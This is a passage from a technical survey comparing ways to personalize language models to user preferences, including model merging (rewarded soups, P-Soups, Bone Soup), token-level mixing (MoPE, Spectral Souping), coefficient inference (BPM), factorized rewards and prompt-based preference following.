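The Reddit result is the largest gain over plain merging in these comparisons. A method that states the desired rewards in the prompt scored higher still, at 1.23, but followed changes in the weights less reliably. Bone Soup also pushes the merged model further from its starting point after merging, so the mixed rewards may not explain all of the gain. In a question-answering test with three rewards, rewarded soups produced a worse front than MORL, and Bone Soup produced a better one than both.

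Xie and colleagues motivate their method with a two-parameter example like the one above. Merging with equal preference weights gives an average loss of 3.5, when the best possible is 2.6. A better coefficient for the same two specialists lowers the loss to 2.86. This closes about 70% of the gap without any change to the training, so much of the excess loss in this example comes from a poorly chosen coefficient. Rame and colleagues had already suggested choosing the coefficient on held-out data. They had also tried mixed rewards, and found that their caption models improved when the merge included a model trained on the average of both rewards.

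If every specialist trains on a mix of all the rewards, adding a new reward means retraining every specialist, which loses the main practical advantage that Jang and colleagues claim for P-Soups.

Other work has moved away from the straight line altogether. *Pareto Merging* (2024) learns a set of merged models covering different trade-offs. It reports that, in a test combining eight image classifiers, no model from a baseline method dominated any of the 30 models sampled from the set. The Bone Soup team has since argued that parameters affect text too indirectly for precise control. In *Merge and Guide*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use merging to build a base model, then adjust its token choices with a second merged model.

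### How the two soups differ

A user of rewarded soups could ask for 70% completeness and 30% faithfulness. P-Soups users only choose which preferences to include, and the method gives the chosen specialists equal weight, although its formula permits unequal coefficients. The one-parameter example shows that equal coefficients don't necessarily satisfy equally important preferences equally well. If one reward is much steeper than the others, averaging may reduce it the most.

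The rewards in Rame and colleagues' language experiments mostly favored the same qualities in an answer, while Jang and colleagues chose preferences that contradict each other. P-Soups avoids the conflicts that seem most likely to make merging fail, because each user picks one option per dimension, so it never averages "concise" with "very informative". Users who pick opposing options get different merges. The conflicts within a merge are milder, such as the ABA user's wish for answers that are both simple and complete.

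The two papers also evaluate merging differently. Rame and colleagues scored their merged models with the same reward models that had trained the specialists, and compared the resulting fronts. This shows how close merging comes to MORL, but not whether anyone would prefer the text. Jang and colleagues' judged comparisons are closer to what users care about, but a win rate doesn't measure how much better a model could have been. Rewarded soups also has a control that the P-Soups experiments lack, because its prompts didn't state the desired trade-off. Any change in the summaries as $\lambda$ moved therefore came from the parameters alone.

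Jang and colleagues describe their work as an extension of rewarded soups. They say that Rame and colleagues mostly used reward models trained on the same data, whereas their own reward models learned from feedback on several distinct preferences. In their view, P-Soups therefore shows that merging can combine abilities instead of just acting as an ensemble. Their description of the earlier work fits its four-reward assistant experiment better than its summarization experiments, where separately developed reward models scored completeness and faithfulness. Jang and colleagues clearly did add a test in which each specialist model represented a preference that a user might state in words, and judges checked the merged model's answers against all three preferences.

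## Other ways to personalize a model, and how they compare

P-Soups builds the user's preferences into the model's parameters before the model generates any text. Some other methods keep the preference-specific models separate and combine their predictions during generation. Others infer preferences from the user's choices between answers, or train one model to follow preferences given in the prompt.

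### Mixing predictions token by token

Zhou and colleagues make two objections to merging. First, it uses the same average in every context. In their example, a user wants a humorous, harmless and non-technical poem about tulips. The humorous specialist might write a suitable poem alone, but averaging its parameters with those of the other two can dilute the humor. Second, merging makes it harder to serve many people at once. Servers save time by processing requests in batches, but each merged model suits only one combination of preferences, so a provider must either handle the combinations in turn or keep many merged models loaded. This matters less when the specialists are adapters, because an adapter merged from three others is still small enough for a system such as S-LoRA to serve many of them at once.

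Their alternative, Mixture of Preference Experts (MoPE), runs the user's three specialists side by side. Specialist $i$ gives each possible next token a probability $p_i$, and a small control model sets weights $\alpha_i$ that sum to 1:

$$p(\text{token}) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, p_i(\text{token})$$

Suppose a pun would fit at some point in an answer, and the friendly specialist gives it a probability of 0.30 while the other two give it 0.02 and 0.01. Equal weights make the pun's probability 0.11, and a weight of 0.8 on the friendly specialist makes it 0.24. The control model takes the text so far as input, so it can give the friendly specialist the most weight for this word and a different one the most for the next. Shi and colleagues' rule multiplies probabilities instead of adding them, so a low probability from any specialist can nearly rule out a token. With equal weights, it would give the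 pun only 0.04 before rescaling. Zhou and colleagues tested both methods with fixed equal weights, and adding did slightly better, with an average win rate of 56.5% against 54.6% for multiplying.

Zhou and colleagues train the control model, which has 160 million parameters, with reinforcement learning while keeping the specialists fixed. To put the separate reward models on a common scale, they convert each score into the probability that the answer beats a reference answer, then average the three probabilities. This addresses the mismatch in scales that Jang and colleagues suspected in their own experiments. MoPE needs only the specialists' output probabilities, so it could in principle combine closed models that share a vocabulary. But it has to run three 7-billion-parameter models for every token, and each added specialist needs more computation and memory.

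Zhou and colleagues tested these methods on the same 50 questions and eight simulated users as Jang and colleagues, with newly trained specialists and GPT-4 as judge. P-Soups won 51.34% of its decided comparisons with preference prompting and 45.98% of those with a single model trained on all eight combinations by multi-objective reinforcement learning. Each pair of methods had at most 400 decided comparisons, so the standard error is at least 2.5 points. The replication therefore found no clear difference between merging and prompting, and only a weak sign that merging was worse than multi-objective training. Multi-objective training clearly beat prompting, winning 58.80% of their decided comparisons.

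MoPE's results are less reliable. Its win rate against P-Soups is 54.59% in its row of the results table, but P-Soups' win rate against MoPE is 47.19% in another row. The two should add up to 100%, because ties are left out. All four of MoPE's comparisons have this problem, and none of the others do. If MoPE's row is right, its average win rate is the highest, at 62.00%. If the other rows are right, its average is 59.42%, behind multi-objective training at 60.93%. In either case, multi-objective training narrowly beats MoPE when the two are compared directly.

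The sample answers suggest that the 7-billion-parameter base model limited all these methods. When an AAA user asks for an explanation of TypeScript and duck typing (two programming concepts), P-Soups compares them to six pairs, such as a superhero and sidekick or a teacher and helper, and then repeats the first. MoPE's answer is shorter, but it also compares TypeScript to a superhero and never explains what duck typing is.

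### Learning the weights from a user's choices

MoPE's users still have to name their preferences. Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Souping*, a May paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, learn how to weight the specialists from the user's choices between pairs of answers. Their method mixes logits, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities. If the base model gives a token the logit $\ell_0$ and specialist $k$ gives it $\ell_k$, the personalized logit is

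$$\ell = \ell_0 + \sum_k \lambda_k(\ell_k - \ell_0).$$

The weight $\lambda_k$ scales specialist $k$'s difference from the base model, and a negative weight pushes the answer away from that specialist's style. Because the specialists stay fixed, ordinary logistic regression can fit the weights, predicting which of two answers the user chose from how strongly each specialist favors one over the other.

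The theory behind this addresses a weakness in mixing models token by token. A token's value depends on how the answer will continue, and a model that serves a mixture of rewards will continue differently from any of the specialists. Adding up the specialists' scores for the next token is therefore not generally optimal, even if the user's reward is a simple sum of theirs. Chow and colleagues assume that every reward is a linear function of features the base model already computes, $r = \psi^\top \nu$, where $\psi$ is the list of features and $\nu$ holds one weight for each. They then prove that each token's long-run value is linear in the same features. Each specialist thus corresponds to a list of feature weights, and mixing logits can reproduce the user's ideal model if that model's list is a weighted sum of the specialists' lists. They justify the assumption by the richness of a language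 model's features, which seems plausible for tone or length but less so for factual accuracy.

Their bound on the loss of performance doesn't reach zero even in that ideal case. A rich enough set of specialists removes the part that measures how badly the specialists' lists fit the user's. But a term for any mismatch between the user's reward weights and the learned $\lambda_k$ can remain, as can a penalty for negative weights. Chow and colleagues acknowledge this, although their introduction describes performance as "arbitrarily close" to that of a model trained for the user.

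They tested the method with Google's Gemma 3 models on general chat, on writing prompts for an image generator and on sleep coaching. Averaged over five simulated users per task, it achieved 83%, 88% and 72% of the performance of a model trained separately for each user with RLHF. It also beat P-Soups on all three tasks, even after they tuned the P-Soups merge coefficients, which is better evidence against merging than a win over equal coefficients would be. However, the users were reward models and other programs, so the result may not carry over to people.

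Spectral Souping also used far more specialists than the six in Jang and colleagues' experiments: 30 for chat, 32 for image prompts and 15 for coaching. When the team removed specialists at random, performance fell sharply once fewer than seven remained for chat, five for image prompts or thirteen for coaching. Coaching therefore needed nearly all of its specialists, which covered three levels of each of five personality traits, one specialist per level. The most accurate version of the method also has to compute logits from every specialist it uses for each token.

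### Inferring merge coefficients

Users' choices can also supply the coefficients for an ordinary merge, which avoids running several specialists at once. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, published in September, call their method Bayesian Pairwise Merging (BPM). It assumes that a user weighs several known rewards, such as completeness and brevity, and chooses answer A over answer B with probability

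$$P(A) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{w^\top d}{\tau}\right),$$

where $w$ contains the user's unknown weights, $d$ contains the differences between the two answers' reward scores after rescaling, and a smaller $\tau$ means more consistent choices. Suppose A scores 1 higher on brevity and 1 lower on completeness. A user who puts 80% of the weight on brevity and 20% on completeness, with $\tau = 0.5$, would choose A 77% of the time. BPM starts from a range of possible weights centered on equality, updates their probabilities after each choice, and uses the average of the remaining possibilities as the merge coefficients. A user who has made no choices gets the uniform merge.

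Shen and colleagues trained 29 specialist models for summarizing radiology reports, 21 for captioning images and 16 for writing stories. Language models simulated the users from descriptions such as "ward clinician" or "children's librarian", and later judged the results. The table gives BPM's win rates in percent after 100 and 500 choices. A figure below 50 means the other method did better.

| BPM against | Radiology, 100 | Radiology, 500 | Captions, 100 | Captions, 500 | Stories, 100 | Stories, 500 |
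|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform merge | 91.7 | 88.4 | 77.1 | 78.7 | 64.3 | 76.1 |
| Adapted Spectral Souping | 24.3 | 50.2 | 15.6 | 19.2 | 33.2 | 33.7 |
| A model trained for each user | 37.9 | 57.6 | 7.9 | 16.0 | 36.1 | 49.0 |

The first row shows that equal coefficients lose much of what a set of specialists can do, at least with 16 or more specialists. P-Soups partly avoids this problem by merging only the specialists the user chose. The win rates are somewhat inflated because they exclude every comparison where the judge changed its verdict when the answers' order was swapped. Counting ties and reversals as half a win lowers BPM's win rates against the uniform merge at 100 choices to 76.5%, 71.9% and 58.6%.

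The adapted version of Spectral Souping estimates its weights from the same reward scores as BPM but allows negative weights. It did better than BPM on all three tasks at 100 choices, even when both methods merged the adapters in the same way. BPM's choice model also produced better answers at 100 choices when Shen and colleagues dropped the starting assumptions and used the single best-fitting set of weights. BPM's weights varied less across samples of choices, but the method seems to have kept them too close to equal.

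Each user's own model was trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a model on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, without a reward model. These models did better than merging at 100 choices, which weakens the case for merging because they didn't take much compute to train. Each took 40 training steps on a new adapter, while each specialist took 100. The 16 story specialists together took as many steps as 40 personal adapters, and each of their steps used more compute because the model had to write 128 answers. Merging needs less compute than DPO when there are many users, since a new user requires no training. BPM caught up with DPO on radiology and stories at 500 choices, but the DPO runs stayed at 40 steps of 32 pairs. They went through each pair about 13 times with 100 choices and only two or three times with 500, which may have limited DPO's results at 500.

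BPM normally averages the two thin matrices of each adapter separately. When Shen and colleagues averaged their products instead, with the same coefficients, the resulting models beat the usual version in 57.5% of comparisons on captions and 53.0% on stories, with no clear difference on radiology. Averaging the matrices separately therefore loses a little quality, though in theory it could fail completely.

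The only human judgments came from one author, who chose captions first as the editor of a children's picture book and then as a magazine editor. In each role, the author preferred the model fitted to that role's choices, by 89 to 5 and 93 to 3. The author wasn't told which model wrote each caption but knew the hypothesis, and a caption for six-year-olds is easy to recognize. These were also instructed preferences, as in Jang and colleagues' experiments.

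### Learning what people's preferences have in common

BPM needs someone to define the rewards in advance. Two methods from 2024 instead learn to represent users from data on many people. Li and colleagues introduced P-RLHF in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*. An encoder turns information about a user into a vector, and a form of DPO trains the language model to use that vector when it answers. Variational preference learning, by Poddar and colleagues, applies a similar idea to the reward model. Its encoder turns a user's past choices into a vector with some random noise, and the reward model uses that vector to score answers. The noise forces the reward model to give sensible scores across the whole range of vectors, including those of new users. Bose, Xiong and colleagues argue in *LoRe* (2025) that such methods still need a lot of data from each user.

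Their solution is to give each user only a few numbers to learn. *LoRe* and a similar paper, *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025), write user $i$'s reward as a weighted sum of shared base rewards $\phi_j$:

$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_j \lambda_{ij}\,\phi_j(x,y)$$

Training on many people's choices produces both the base rewards and the weights, much as a film recommender learns dimensions of taste from ratings. For a new user, the base rewards stay fixed, and a few choices are enough to estimate the weights. Nobody has to decide in advance that expertise and tone are the dimensions that matter. But the dimensions have no names, so users can't simply switch one off, and the first stage needs records of who made each choice. The method also produces only a reward, and turning it into answers takes another step. Bose and colleagues suggest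 training one specialist for each base reward and combining them with methods such as P-Soups.

PReF, a method from Shenfeld and colleagues, also selects which questions to ask. It shows each new user the pairs of answers for which it can predict their preference least confidently, and estimates their weights from 10 to 20 choices. In a test with real users, GPT-4o answers adjusted with PReF won 67% of comparisons with its default answers. This matters more than a higher win rate with simulated users, because people were judging answers fitted to their own tastes. But the default answers weren't personalized, so the result doesn't show whether PReF would work better than giving GPT-4o a few sentences of written instructions.

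Learned representations can also do worse than no personalization. Lee, Kweon and colleagues measured how often several reward models correctly predicted a user's choices on PersonalLLM, a benchmark of simulated users. In the setting with the most diverse users, a non-personalized Bradley–Terry reward model predicted 90.4% of choices correctly, compared with 89.0% for LoRe, 87.7% for PReF and 86.6% for variational preference learning. PReF scored 94.4% for users in its training data but 81.1% for new ones. The team's own method, which also tracks uncertainty about each user, reached 95.3%.

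The benchmark in *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025) may make pooling look better than it is. Each simulated user is a weighted average of ten existing reward models, and in the most diverse setting each user is close to a single model. All ten models were good at judging general quality, so they probably agreed on many pairs. Zollo and colleagues say they don't claim that their users faithfully represent people.

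### One model that reads written preferences

The simplest way to give a model a preference is to state it in the prompt. Jang and colleagues' efficiency argument assumes that a model prompted this way must be trained on every combination of preferences it will be given. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, tested whether one model could follow preferences that were not in its training data. For each of about 66,000 instructions, they had GPT-4 Turbo write three system messages, which are standing instructions that come before the user's request. Each message described a reader's wishes about style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo also wrote an answer to suit each message. The team then trained Mistral 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to imitate all 197,000 answers, and called the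 result Janus.

The test used 921 combinations of an instruction and a new system message. Human judges preferred Janus's answer, or found both answers good, in 75.2% of comparisons with Mistral's own chat version of the same base model and 66.4% of those with GPT-4. This is good evidence that a model can handle new combinations of written preferences without being trained on each one. It is not a direct test against merging, because Janus had a better base model than Tulu-7B and learned from a much stronger teacher.

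Only part of the improvement came from reading preferences. Lee, Park and colleagues trained the same base model on several versions of the data and had GPT-4 Turbo score the results from 1 to 5. Training on generally helpful answers gave 3.88. Training on the varied answers without their system messages gave 4.01, and including the messages gave 4.17, so nearly half of the gain came from the answers alone. Janus's scores also fell only slightly when the team withheld the system messages during the test, which suggests that the scores depended heavily on general quality.

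Later work studies which preferences to put in the prompt. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference Adaptation for Large Language Model Personalization via Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, start with a long written profile of a user, much of which is irrelevant to any one task. Their method, AlignXada, shortens the profile for each task without training a model. One language model writes instructions for shortening profiles, another applies them, and the first revises the instructions after seeing where the resulting answers failed. Across 13 tasks and three models, including GPT-5 mini, the shortened profiles improved 33 of 39 results and raised scores by an average of 3.82 points, while keeping 22.8% of the text. On one benchmark, the shortened profiles retained 83.3% of the relevant facts about the user, so some useful information was lost.

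Written preferences also did well in Shen and colleagues' experiments. One comparison method had a language model write down the principles behind a user's choices, then added them to the unmerged base model's prompt. After 100 choices, BPM won 63.9% of the time against this method on radiology, but the two were about even on captions (50.2%) and stories (52.0%). After 500 choices, BPM won at least 60% of the time on every task. The setup may have favored the written principles, because each simulated user was a written description. But the base models had only 2 to 4 billion parameters, and larger models usually follow such instructions better.
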